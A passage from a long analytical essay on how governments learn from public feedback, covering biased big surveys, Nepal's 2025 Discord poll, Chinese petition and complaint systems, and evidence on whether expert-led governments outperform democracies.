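The errors in Meng's formula also appeared in two very large surveys of Covid vaccination. These surveys are a good test because official records later came close to the right answer. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared both surveys with a much smaller poll.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in May 2021 |
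|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | about 4 points too high |

The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the Facebook survey put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70 percent, when the true figure was 53 percent. In April, the survey's quarter of a million weekly responses were less informative than a random sample of ten people. The small poll did better largely because Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses, and had given tablets and internet access to those who had none.

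The big surveys also exaggerated the speed of vaccination, because their bias didn't stay the same from week to week. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 and 14 in May.

In a reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that a survey can estimate a national total poorly and still be useful for other purposes. It argues that the Facebook survey was worth thousands or tens of thousands of random responses a week for deciding which areas need resources. Bradley and colleagues checked whether the survey ranked the states correctly, using a correlation that would be 1 if the order were perfect and 0 if it were no better than chance. The correlation was only 0.31 in March but 0.78 in May. Officials could have used the May ranking to decide where to send mobile clinics, but they could not have had much confidence in the March ranking.

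These surveys asked people a simple factual question about themselves. Opinions on immigration are harder to measure, and there is no official record of them that could be used to correct survey results.

### What weighting can fix

Some groups answer polls more than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If women make up half of the population but only a quarter of a sample, each woman's answer counts for more. This can work well. Before the 2012 American election, Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled about 346,000 users of the Xbox games console, 93 percent of them men. They used a statistical model to adjust for sex, age, education, past vote and other characteristics, and their estimates were close to those of the leading poll analysts.

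Their users had answered questions about all those characteristics, but a post about immigration usually doesn't include its author's age, education or last vote. An official could try to guess them from the author's name and photograph, but the guesses would add new errors, and many people would reasonably regard the guessing as surveillance.

Weighting also works only if the people who speak up resemble the people in the same group who stay silent. Weighting by age will fix the count if opponents of the plan post more only because they are older, but not if a 60-year-old opponent is still four times as likely to post as a 60-year-old supporter. The Facebook vaccine survey left education and race out of its weights, which explains part of its error, but the Census Bureau's survey included both and was still more than ten points off. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*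 (2026) applies Meng's method to a 2024 election poll whose respondents were chosen to match the population, and finds bias in it too.

The standard measure of a weighted sample's precision doesn't reveal this remaining bias. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, the measure accounts for uneven weights but not for differences between people who answered and people who didn't. So weighting is worth doing, but officials also need an independent random survey to check whether it has worked.

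### Faults and new problems

Posts are much more useful for finding out whether something has gone wrong. A city needs only one accurate report to learn that a water main has burst. The person who sends it doesn't have to be typical of the public, and an inspector can check whether the report is true.

Scientists at the United States Geological Survey built a system to detect earthquakes from sudden jumps in the number of tweets containing the word "earthquake" or its equivalent in other languages. In five months it detected 48 earthquakes around the world, three quarters of them within two minutes, with only two false alarms. Over the same period the agency's own catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes, most of them too small or too remote for anyone to tweet about. Similarly, city officials can usually act on reports of burst pipes, but they can't assume that the pipes are fine in a district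 where nobody reports anything.

Posts can also reveal problems that no survey has asked about, which answers one of Beer's complaints about opinion polls. A survey in 2019 wouldn't have included a question on the price of face masks. It makes sense for officials to find problems through posts, then measure how common they are with random surveys.

### Complaints, preferences and considered judgments

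Even a perfect count of posts would mix different kinds of statements. A complaint is a report that something is wrong, such as a patient waiting three weeks for a doctor's appointment after the town grew. A preference is a ranking of possible policies, such as favoring admitting fewer foreign workers over admitting more. A considered judgment is the view someone reaches after learning each policy's drawbacks and hearing from people who disagree. The same patient might or might not still want fewer workers after learning that half of the nurses at the surgery came from abroad.

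People's views on immigration can change a lot after they learn about it and discuss it. In 2019 James Fishkin and Larry Diamond of Stanford gathered about 500 randomly selected American voters for a long weekend, gave them briefing papers, and had them discuss policy in small groups and question experts. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 66 percent to 34 percent. These unusually good conditions may have produced unusually moderate views, so the result doesn't show what those voters would think a year later. But an official who acted on their first answers would have followed views that many of the Republicans gave up within days.

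A defender of posts could argue that they contain information an ordinary poll misses. The opponents who posted three times may care more than the supporters who posted once, and perhaps they should count for more. Suppose the plan is worth $100 to each of its 600 supporters and costs each of its 400 opponents $200. It would pass a majority vote but fail a comparison of total gains and losses, because the supporters would gain $60,000 and the opponents would lose $80,000.

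This is a fair criticism of simple polls, but how much people post is a poor measure of how much they stand to lose, because it also depends on free time, habit and how much they dislike the other party, as Törnberg's surveys suggest. As with the crowded buses, better measurement wouldn't determine the right policy. In the example, officials know every gain and loss to the dollar, but they still have to decide whether to follow the majority or choose the option with the larger total gain, or perhaps to compensate the losers.

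Considered judgments don't remove that choice either. If all 1,000 people studied the plan for a month, some would still put more weight on wages and others on staffing the hospital.

### Nepal's Discord poll

In September 2025 an online poll helped to choose the head of Nepal's government. On 4 September the government had blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered under its new rules, including Facebook, YouTube and X. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children showing off luxury goods. They organised a protest for 8 September, largely on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers that the government had not blocked. Police opened fire on the crowd and 19 people died that day. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, after protesters had set fire to parliament and other public buildings. More than 70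 people died in all.

The posts had given some warning. According to Nieman Reports, a few children of police officers tried to alert their parents, but the authorities seem to have assumed the march would be another small demonstration. One source recalled Oli asking, "What is this thing called Discord?" His government had enough information about the public's anger, but responded by blocking most of the platforms where people were expressing it.

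The protesters had no leader, and the army chief wanted somebody to negotiate with. The volunteer group Hami Nepal ran a Discord server named Youth Against Corruption, where members debated for hours who should lead the country and voted in polls. *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) reports that 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted. Half of the voters chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for being tough on corruption.

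The poll was a very weak measure of what Nepalis wanted. Its 7,586 votes represented at most 0.04 percent of Nepal's roughly 18.9 million eligible voters. Some participants lived abroad, and nobody checked participants' identities. If *r* was 0.005, as in the American survey, the poll was about as accurate as a random sample of 16 people. Chowdhury (2025), in *Leaderless and Logged In*, quotes a participant who recalled that the invitation passed from person to person and that many people joined with little knowledge of the constitution. She also found the debate authentic, partly because the big parties' youth wings weren't there.

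The poll also didn't put Karki in office by itself. The Kathmandu Post's *Five days, five questions* (2026) describes Army Headquarters as the centre of efforts to form a new government. The constitution barred former Supreme Court judges from public office, as International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025) explains, so President Ram Chandra Poudel invoked exceptional powers to appoint her on 12 September. He then dissolved parliament on her recommendation, and several people challenged the dissolution in court. Rutgers University researcher Kiran Garimella told Chowdhury that a core group had probably settled on a respected figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification."

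That may be too cynical, because the organisers didn't simply get their favourite. Some members of Hami Nepal reportedly preferred Balendra Shah, a rapper and engineer who was mayor of Kathmandu, but he turned down the interim job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Parliamentary Elections in Nepal* (2026). Still, if the president or the army had rejected Karki, the only way for the 7,586 voters to install her would have been to protest again.

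Karki's main task was to hold an election, which took place on 5 March 2026. Shah stood for the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), founded in 2022. The party won 182 of the 275 seats, and Shah defeated Oli in Oli's own constituency by almost 50,000 votes. Opinion polls had not shown a clear winner, according to PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. Shah had been one of the first people mentioned on Discord, so the online discussion reflected a real demand for new leaders, perhaps earlier than the polls did.

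It could not show how many people shared that demand. *Voter turnout revised to 60 percent lowest since 1991* (Ghimire, 2026) reports that 11,312,445 people voted in the election, a turnout of 59.84 percent and about 1,500 times the number who voted in the Discord poll. The party won 47.82 percent of the nationwide party vote (Khabarhub, *PR vote counting concludes as RSP gets 47.82%*, 2026), so slightly more than half of those voters chose other parties. Someone who followed only the Discord server would have known little about them.

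The election was distorted too. Most seats go to whoever comes first in a district, so 48 percent of the vote won 66 percent of the seats. Many of the about 2.1 million Nepalis living abroad couldn't vote (Accountability Lab, *Nepal Election Monitoring 09*, 2026), although they could speak on Discord. Social media also influenced the vote. Gyawali describes a teenager too young to vote who asked on Reddit how to win over their parents. One reply suggested opening the parents' Facebook account, blocking the politicians they liked and following Shah.

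But everyone knew beforehand who could vote and how votes would turn into seats, and Oli's party had to accept 25 seats under those rules. Even on Discord, many participants saw their poll as a way to get to an election. "We just have to hold an election," one said during the debate.

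## Does feedback discipline officials who cannot be voted out?

Reporting a burst water main helps only if somebody repairs it. An elected mayor has a reason to make her staff fix broken pipes, because she may lose the next election if too many stay broken. Officials who never face an election need some other reason, and China is the largest test of whether they have one. China doesn't choose the leaders of its cities, provinces or ministries through competitive elections, but its governments collect complaints on an enormous scale through petition offices, hotlines, phone apps and online message boards.

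### Who can punish a Chinese official?

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. A prefecture is usually a city and the countryside around it. Communist Party leaders at each level control the promotions of the leaders one level below, and score them against targets for economic growth, public order and clean government. Some targets carry a veto, so a county leader who fails to prevent unrest may lose his chance of promotion however fast the county's economy grows.

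Suppose county officials seize a farmer's land. She can't dismiss the county's party secretary, but the prefecture's leaders can end his career. Her complaint threatens him only if it reaches the prefecture and somebody there wants to act on it. Pan and Chen (2018) point out in *Concealing Corruption* that superiors, not the public, have the power to sanction officials in this system.

The superiors do have reasons to listen. A scandal in the county could damage the careers of the prefecture's leaders too. Official inspectors may collude with the people they inspect, whereas a farmer who has lost her land has little reason to protect the officials who took it. Complaints let the party monitor officials through millions of people it doesn't have to pay. Local officials in China are therefore accountable to their superiors, but the national leaders have no superiors to hold them accountable.

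### What a threat adds to a request

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether pressure makes local officials more helpful. They used county governments' web forums to ask each of 2,103 counties for help getting *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households. The writer said he and his wife had lost their jobs, had a sick mother and a schoolboy to support, and had been turned down for the benefit by a local committee.

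A quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. In the others, the writer added a sentence or two saying that people around him had the same problem and they would decide together what to do, that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, or that he was a loyal, longtime party member.

| Added to the request | Counties | Any reply | Full information on how to apply |
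|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | 18% |
| Neighbours may act together | 525 | 42% | 25% |
| Report to higher officials | 531 | 40% | 23% |
| Loyal party member | 528 | 36% | 18% |

Both threats increased replies, but the small increase in replies to the loyal party member could be due to chance. When the writer mentioned his neighbours, the share of counties that replied publicly rose from 21 to 32 percent. When he threatened to complain to their superiors, public replies increased by less than half as much, and that increase could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials who fear a crowd reply publicly so that everyone in it sees the answer, while those who fear their superiors prefer to settle the matter quietly.

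This is good evidence that officials nobody can vote out still respond to pressure, because the counties differed only by chance and by what the writer added. The threats were also so mild that several people who read the wording beforehand doubted it would have any effect. But even under threat, most counties didn't reply. The family was fictional, so the experiment measured answers and not payments, and an official who explained the rules for *dibao* well could still have turned down every applicant.

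### From replies to policy

Reply rates are much higher on the Local Leader Message Board, a national site run by the online arm of the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Local officials can't delete embarrassing posts from it, and their superiors can read everything. In *How institutionalized feedback works*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) analysed 238,835 messages sent through the board to prefectural party secretaries in 2020 and 2021. Almost 98 percent received a reply.

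About 71 percent of the replies contained something concrete. In 46 percent, officials reported taking some action, and in 15 percent they reported solving the problem. Not every message contained a problem to solve, since people also used the board to ask questions, make suggestions and say thank you. Even so, the 98 percent reply rate makes the results for petitioners look much better than they were.

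Wang and colleagues found that the odds of getting a concrete reply were about 1.4 times as high for complaints as for other messages, after allowing for the topic, the city and the leader's background. If 70 percent of other messages got one, about 77 percent of complaints would. The researchers suggest that officials want to know who is unhappy and fear blame if the trouble grows. But angrier wording accounted for only about 7 percent of the difference, and signs of possible unrest for 1 to 3 percent, so most of it remains unexplained.

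Wang and colleagues then collected 793,119 messages from a board run by the city of Wuhan, and analysed those from 2019 to rule out the effects of the pandemic. Complaints again got more concrete replies, but officials were no more likely to report solving the problem. The researchers think that local offices may lack the money and authority to settle difficult cases, and that a board run from Beijing puts more pressure on them. For both boards, they had to rely on officials' own accounts of their work.

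Officials can also solve one person's problem without changing policy. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, looked for effects on policy using more than 900,000 petitions from the national board. They estimated that 45 percent came from villages, small towns and suburbs, so the board attracted many people with little political influence. They compared the number of petitions about each city with that city government's annual work report, which sets out its plans. On average, 8 percent of a report was devoted to social welfare. For a typical city, about 155 extra petitions in a year went with an increase of half a percentage point in that share in the next report.

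Petitions from rural people about money, such as benefits or compensation for land, accounted for most of this. They were also associated with wider *dibao* coverage and higher *dibao* spending, so the change went beyond the wording of reports. This is the best evidence in the Chinese research that feedback can shift a government's priorities. It is weaker than an experiment, because a bad year for farmers could produce both more petitions and more welfare. Jiang and colleagues controlled for protests, local finances and the economy, and a second statistical method meant to address hidden causes gave similar results. The petitioners were also asking for something the central government wanted, since it had extended *dibao* to the whole countryside in 2007.

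### Ten likes and a factory inspection

An experiment on pollution in China separates the information in a complaint from the pressure it creates. The environment ministry has automatic monitors at 24,620 large plants, which together produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. The monitors send hourly readings to regulators and public websites, so regulators can see every recorded violation without a complaint. Yet more than a third of the plants broke the limits in 2019.

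Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, checked these readings every day for eight months. For each plant, they randomly chose whether volunteers would respond to violations with a public complaint on the social network Weibo, a private complaint to the regulator or the firm, or no complaint. Public complaints cut later violations by more than 60 percent, while private complaints with much the same wording cut them by about 25 percent. The average sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions from plants in the public group fell by 12 percent.

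The complaints showed regulators that somebody minded the pollution and, if they were public, that other people could see whether the regulators acted. They contained no new information about the pollution itself. To test the effect of visibility, researchers added ten likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts, which would normally have received fewer than one, and regulators became about 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant.

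Inspectors might have neglected other factories to deal with these factories. To check, the researchers targeted 95 percent of the plants in some prefectures and 70 percent in others. They found no sign that untargeted plants polluted more, and the air appeared to be cleaner in the prefectures where they targeted more plants.

This supports Beer's hope that a public meter would make officials respond to readings they could otherwise ignore. It also shows a weakness, because ten likes cost very little. These came from researchers trying to reduce pollution, but a factory owner could buy the same number to get inspectors sent to a competitor.

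The volunteers were asking regulators to enforce limits the central government had already set, not to tighten them, and they did so during the government's own campaign against pollution. According to Buntaine and colleagues, public complaints seem to have shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest. The posts mattered because they could lead to worse consequences for the regulator than more posts. Even so, many went unanswered. Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China* reports 1,161 official responses to nearly 3,000 complaints.

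### What the province never heard

A complaint about corruption often has to pass through the people it accuses, or their friends. In December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of a propaganda department in a prefecture in south central China, whose jobs included collecting online complaints and reporting them to the province. Pan and Chen found 3,423 complaints in the department's reports from 2012 to 2014, and could see which reports had gone to the province and which had stayed in the prefecture.

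The study concentrated on 1,412 different complaints from 2014, of which the department had forwarded 590, or 42 percent. It forwarded 50 percent of complaints about wrongdoing in counties where the prefecture's leaders had few ties (68 of 136), compared with 38 percent in counties where several of those leaders had been born or had worked (71 of 187). It forwarded 22 percent of complaints that accused the prefecture government itself (17 of 78).

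Accusations that reached the province could be very similar to ones that didn't. Provincial officials were told that a police chief in one county had led his officers in torturing suspects, but not that officers in a better-connected county had beaten people outside an official conference on social stability. The pattern remained after Pan and Chen allowed for other explanations, including how many people a complaint affected and whether the writer had seen the events in person. Nobody had checked whether the accusations were true, but people seem unlikely to have lied more about counties where the prefecture's leaders had worked.

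The department depended on the leaders it was supposed to report on, because they controlled its head's career. It could also protect them safely by sending the province dozens of genuine complaints about schools and rubbish. An official who does this appears to be doing his job, whereas one who invents economic statistics may leave evidence of a lie. By the end of 2016, the national anti-corruption campaign had not caught any of the prefecture-level officials.

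One prefecture's emails can't show how common this is, and the province may have learned some of the missing facts by telephone. But the prefecture's incentives weren't unusual. In a random sample of 54 prefectures, Pan and Chen found that 45 had leaders with similar promotion prospects, serving under provincial leaders who had already reached high rank.

It would have helped if the province had read the posts itself. Most of them were still online, on sites that the prefecture couldn't censor. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found that Weibo posts linking named officials to corruption predicted later charges against them. But reading the posts removes only the excuse of not knowing. A provincial leader may be sharing in the profits, or may prefer to say later that his subordinates misled him, and in Deutsch's terms he still has the power not to learn.

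### Goodhart's law at the petition office

Even an honest superior can't read every complaint in a large city, so he is likely to look at statistics. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the usual version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

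Suppose a petition office receives 100 complaints a week. Sixty take an hour each to solve, and the other 40 take ten hours each. The staff have 160 hours. If they reply only when they have solved a complaint, they can solve all 60 easy cases and ten hard ones. Their reply rate is 70 percent, which is also the share of complaints they have solved.

Now their superiors demand a reply to every complaint within a week. A standard letter takes 15 minutes. The staff can solve the 60 easy cases, send 40 letters and score 100 percent, with 90 hours to spare. They could use those hours to solve nine hard cases, but that would not raise their score. The reply rate has risen from 70 to 100 percent, while the number of solved problems has fallen from 70 to between 60 and 69. Their superiors can't tell the exact number.

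*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) describes something very similar in a district of about 1.12 million people in a large Chinese city. The district's petition app is modeled on food delivery apps. Residents scan a code to request help, the petition office sends the request to the right department, and the residents rate the service. Officials must reply within seven days or face discipline, but what they write in the reply matters much less.

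Hu and colleagues studied 861 petitions from the district's website and interviewed 28 petition officials. The district completed 91 percent of its cases in a year, but resolved only 32.4 percent of environmental complaints, the largest category. One official said that completing a case usually meant telling the petitioner the outcome. If the law gave no basis for a demand, or the office had no money for it, staff could "only do it perfunctorily." Residents who wanted the government to close chemical plants emitting toxic gas received a reply about a suspended housing project for farmers.

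The paper calls this mechanical responsiveness, meaning replies officials write to satisfy their superiors rather than the public. The true record is probably worse than these figures, because the district didn't publish its most sensitive cases. Disputes about demolished homes and unfinished apartment blocks rarely appeared on the website.

The district uses one obvious remedy, which is to include public satisfaction ratings in its assessments, but the ratings fall on a petition office that can't order other departments to do anything. One of the office's new receptionists, Ms Fang, dealt with migrant workers whose employer owed wages to more than 130 people. Officials arranged mediation, and the employer agreed to pay within ten days. One worker wanted his money within five days, shouted at Ms Fang and reported her for inaction. She said she was disciplined and had learned to be "cold and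 neutral" with petitioners.

So punishment doesn't improve service if it falls on someone who can't solve the problem. It can also make solving problems riskier than replying with a standard letter. After the district introduced the app, more people took their complaints to higher levels of government, even as the reply rate rose. Yet national media praised the scheme as a model, and the petition office's top leaders moved to the party's discipline commission in 2024.

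Officials can game figures more easily in some places than in others. Chinese officials also have reason to inflate their cities' economic output, because growth counts towards promotion. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) finds that city governments' posts about output on WeChat reduced this manipulation, and reduced it more where residents were more engaged in public life. Figures may be harder to fake when people can compare them with what they see around them. Residents near the chemical plants know that nobody has closed them, but the local officials' superiors see only a spreadsheet in which the case is marked complete.

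### Criticism without organisation

If complaints are useful to the government, censors have reason to leave many of them alone. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which posts disappeared. Censors were no more likely to delete a post for harshly criticizing leaders or policies, but they were more likely to delete posts that could help bring people together for a protest, even if those posts supported the government.

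Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes a burst of posts after police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011. Censorship rose sharply at the same time, and the Harvard political scientist Gary King attributes the rise to the risk of protest.

This fits the experiment with the county governments, in which officials became more helpful when a petitioner hinted that his neighbours might act together. Censors tried to prevent such collective action. A government that responds to petitioners while blocking collective action can learn about grievances and settle some of them, yet keep the public from gaining its own way to punish officials.

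Other researchers disagree about the censors' aims. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes the view that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, whether or not anyone might organise around it. Much of the evidence for tolerance of criticism dates from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and Hu and colleagues describe tighter control since then. Some of the criticism that King and colleagues found online in 2011 may therefore no longer be safe for a Chinese citizen to post.

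### The end of zero-COVID

Studies of local complaints can't show whether feedback disciplines national leaders, who have no superiors. The end of China's zero-COVID policy is a rare test. For almost three years, the government tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. In spring 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes, many for about two months.

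Residents complained in huge numbers about shortages of food and medicine. They also objected to separating young children with Covid from their parents. The city relaxed that rule within days, but the national policy stayed in place. Censors deleted *Voices of April*, a video made from recordings of people in the lockdown, and users kept posting it again. In May the party's top leaders promised to fight anyone who questioned or rejected the policy.

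The government shortened quarantine in late June but kept the policy. On 11 November it shortened quarantine again and stopped tracing the contacts of contacts. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, where many residents had spent months under lockdown, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that Covid restrictions had kept residents from escaping, which officials denied. Over the next few days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government dropped most of the policy.

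The easing had begun before the protests, and the policy was already failing. A more contagious variant was spreading in many cities at once, reported infections had reached record levels, and local governments were running out of money for testing. The timing suggests that protest achieved within two weeks what complaints hadn't in seven months, but the protests may only have sped up a change the leaders were already making. The episode shows fairly clearly that complaints could change how Shanghai treated children months before the government gave up the policy.

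The government also prepared badly for the reversal. It lifted the restrictions at the start of winter, when only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose. In Deutsch's account, a system that responds late and then too strongly overshoots. Responding to the complaints earlier and more gradually would have left more time to vaccinate old people.

### How elected governments compare

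Chinese petitioners do best when they ask for something cheap that existing policy already allows, and when someone higher up wants it done. In the district that Hu and colleagues studied, officials cleared rubbish from a riverbank within seven days and explained how to insure a newborn baby. They told people who wanted a new subway station that the government would treat their request as a reference for its work. A man whose walls had cracked after a nearby factory was removed got an inspection, then advice to go to court. Petitioners do worst when they accuse the officials who handle the complaint, or people close to them. Complaints also seem to have little effect on policies that national leaders have committed to.

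Elected politicians don't always answer requests for help either. In a 2011 study, Daniel Butler and David Broockman emailed 4,859 American state legislators asking for help registering to vote. About 57 percent replied, and they replied less often when the sender's name sounded Black. The overall response rate was higher than that of the Chinese counties but much lower than that of the national message board. Although the requests were too different for a precise comparison, good service on simple questions clearly doesn't require elections.

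The evidence on policy is harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues found a link between petitions and welfare plans that was larger than an American estimate of how quickly social policy follows public opinion. They rightly warn against reading much into this, because the two studies measured public opinion very differently. Elected governments also listen more to some people than to others. Martin Gilens found that when rich and middle-income Americans disagreed about a policy, the outcome tended to match what the rich wanted, although other researchers point out that the two groups usually agree.

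Democracies also have feedback channels that work between elections. American agencies must publish proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and consider them before finishing the rules. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) examined 12,243 separate requirements in rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency later changed 69 percent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. The comments may not have caused the changes, since controversial requirements may both attract comments and be harder to keep. A change also doesn't always give commenters what they wanted. But a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored evidence that commenters submitted, a remedy that the residents near the chemical plants probably lacked.

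Elections have their clearest advantage in dealing with officials' own wrongdoing. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of randomly chosen Brazilian towns to compare mayors who could stand for another term with those in their last permitted term. The mayors who could stand again stole or misused 27 percent less money. Citizens could complain about either group, and auditors might visit either. The main difference was that voters could still punish the mayors who could stand again at the next election.

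The Chinese government introduced elections for village committees in the 1980s and 1990s. Monica Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found that after a village began to hold elections, popular policies improved and the committee carried out unpopular ones less fully. Higher levels of government had let villagers supervise their leaders partly because those leaders were hard to supervise from a distance. As those governments grew richer and better able to supervise villages themselves, they took power back from the elected committees.

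## Do countries governed by experts get better results?

A government can suppress complaints about its own officials and still run good schools and raise people's incomes. Khanna cares most about results like these, and his main examples are Singapore and China.

### The record of Singapore and China

Singapore's income per person was about $500 at independence in 1965, or roughly $5,000 in today's money. By 2024 it was about $90,000, higher than in the United States. Life expectancy is around 83 years. Singapore's fifteen-year-olds came first in mathematics, reading and science in the 2022 PISA tests, an international comparison of schools. More than three quarters of residents live in flats that the government built, and most of those households own their homes.

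Corruption is rare in Singapore, and the government works hard to recruit able people. It pays for promising students to attend leading universities in return for several years of public service. It sets a new minister's salary at 60 percent of the median income of the thousand highest-earning citizens, or more than a million Singapore dollars a year.

China's economy grew by about 9 percent a year for four decades after 1978, according to official figures. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty. No elected government has lifted so many people out of extreme poverty so quickly.

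Experts' share of the credit is harder to determine. Some of China's early growth came from planners giving up control by letting farming families sell whatever they grew above a quota. South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast under dictators. Both then moved to free elections, kept growing, and are now more than twice as rich per person as China, although their growth started earlier.

### Bell's case for promotion on merit

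The Canadian political theorist Daniel Bell, who has taught in China for many years, defends China's way of choosing leaders in *The China Model* (2015). He favours elections in villages, selection on merit for national leaders, and experiments at the levels in between. He argues that national decisions are harder and that they affect foreigners and future generations, who can't vote. China's top leaders have usually run a county, a city and a province first, whereas Donald Trump became US president in 2017 without ever having held public office.

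Bell wants the system to select leaders for intelligence, social skill and virtue. Exams can test some aspects of intelligence, and he suggests that colleagues judge virtue. He thinks competitive national elections would destroy the system of promotion through the ranks, because a newcomer with a popular message could bypass it. He also admits that Chinese practice falls well short of his ideal, and that rulers chosen this way are prone to corruption.

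Merit seems to matter least in promotions at the top of the Chinese system, which is a problem for Bell's argument because it depends on merit mattering most there. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found that good economic results helped Chinese officials win promotion at the county level but mattered less higher up. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that ties to top leaders raised an official's rank in the party's Central Committee, but they found no sign that economic growth in his province did.

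### Singapore has elections

Singapore and Switzerland, whose systems of government Khanna most wants to combine, both hold elections. Switzerland, which is at least as rich as Singapore, lets voters choose parliament and overrule it.

Singapore's elections are less fair. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959, helped by a compliant press, libel suits against opponents and large multi-member districts that small parties struggle to contest. In May 2025 it won about 66 percent of the vote and 87 of 97 elected seats.

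Voters have still influenced Singapore's government. The public housing programme began in the early 1960s, when the PAP had serious rivals and won an election with only 47 percent of the vote. In 2011 its share fell to 60 percent, the lowest since independence, and the foreign minister lost his seat. The government had been running surveys and consultation offices for years, but it was after this election that it cut ministers' pay by about a third, built flats faster and admitted fewer foreign workers. Singapore's record therefore supports having a well-paid, well-trained civil service, but it is weak evidence that a country could do without voting.

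### Picking two winners

Anyone who studies only the most successful countries will overestimate their form of government. Suppose there are 100 elected and 100 unelected governments. Ten of the unelected ones and three of the elected ones grow very fast for decades, while 30 unelected ones and ten elected ones stagnate for a long time. Ten of the 13 fast growers, or 77 percent, are unelected. But an unelected government in this example is three times as likely to stagnate as to grow very fast, which matters more to a country considering giving up elections. The economist William Easterly has made the same point about real growth miracles.

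Some of the governments that failed had many experts. Ferdinand Marcos, who imposed martial law on the Philippines in 1972, relied on ministers with American degrees whom Filipinos called technocrats. They negotiated with foreign lenders while he handed control of the sugar and coconut trades to his friends. The economy shrank by about 7 percent in 1984 and again in 1985. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet let economists trained at the University of Chicago redesign the economy, which shrank by more than 10 percent in 1982. It then recovered, and grew even faster in the decade after voters removed him.

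### What happens to income after democratisation

A fairer test uses every country with adequate records. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It follows each country over time, because democracies and dictatorships differ in many lasting ways besides their politics. Income tends to dip shortly before a country becomes democratic, so a study that ignored the dip could mistake an ordinary recovery for a benefit of democracy. To avoid this, the paper controls for each country's income in the previous four years.

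They estimated that democracy adds about 0.79 percent to income per person in its first year. Most of that gain carries over into the next year, when democracy adds another 0.79 percent, and so on. Because about 3.7 percent of the accumulated gain fades each year, the total eventually levels off at

0.79 / 0.037 ≈ 21 percent.

The margin of error runs from about 7 to 35 percent. Two other methods, including one based on regional waves of democratisation, gave estimates of 20 to 25 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no sign that democracy holds back poor countries.

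Other economists have reanalysed the same data and mostly found a smaller gain. In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, Pesaran and Smith (2026) object to the assumption that worldwide technical progress benefits every country equally. When they dropped it, the first-year effect rose slightly, to about 0.95 percent, but 16 percent of the gain now faded each year. The long-run total fell below 6 percent and could be due to chance. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) relaxes the assumption differently and gets about 12 percent. Eberhardt lets the effect differ between countries and gets an average of 10 percent. The estimates in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) are higher, from 16 to 26 percent.

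Countries that become democratic often change their foreign alliances too. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that the early economic gains after democratization overlap with these realignments, while a separate link between democracy and growth appears more gradually.

*What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* (Doucette 2024) helps explain why the estimates vary so much. Doucette randomly paired countries' real income histories with other countries' real political histories, added an effect of democracy of known size, and checked how often the standard method detected it. Democracy had to make countries about 16 percent richer for the method to detect the effect four times out of five. Across many reasonable versions of the analysis, the average estimate of democracy's actual effect was about 9 percent. If that is close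 to the truth, many sound studies will miss the effect, and those that detect it will tend to exaggerate it.

So the benefit of democracy may be large, small or hard to distinguish from zero. But the stronger version of Khanna's argument holds only if democracy makes results worse, and very little of this research finds that it does.

*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) is the main exception. Narita estimates that from 2001 to 2019, one standard deviation more democracy, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, cut annual growth by 2.2 percentage points. To isolate the effect of democracy, he uses historical facts that helped shape today's governments, such as death rates among European settlers. He suggests that populism and protectionism have hurt investment and trade in democracies.

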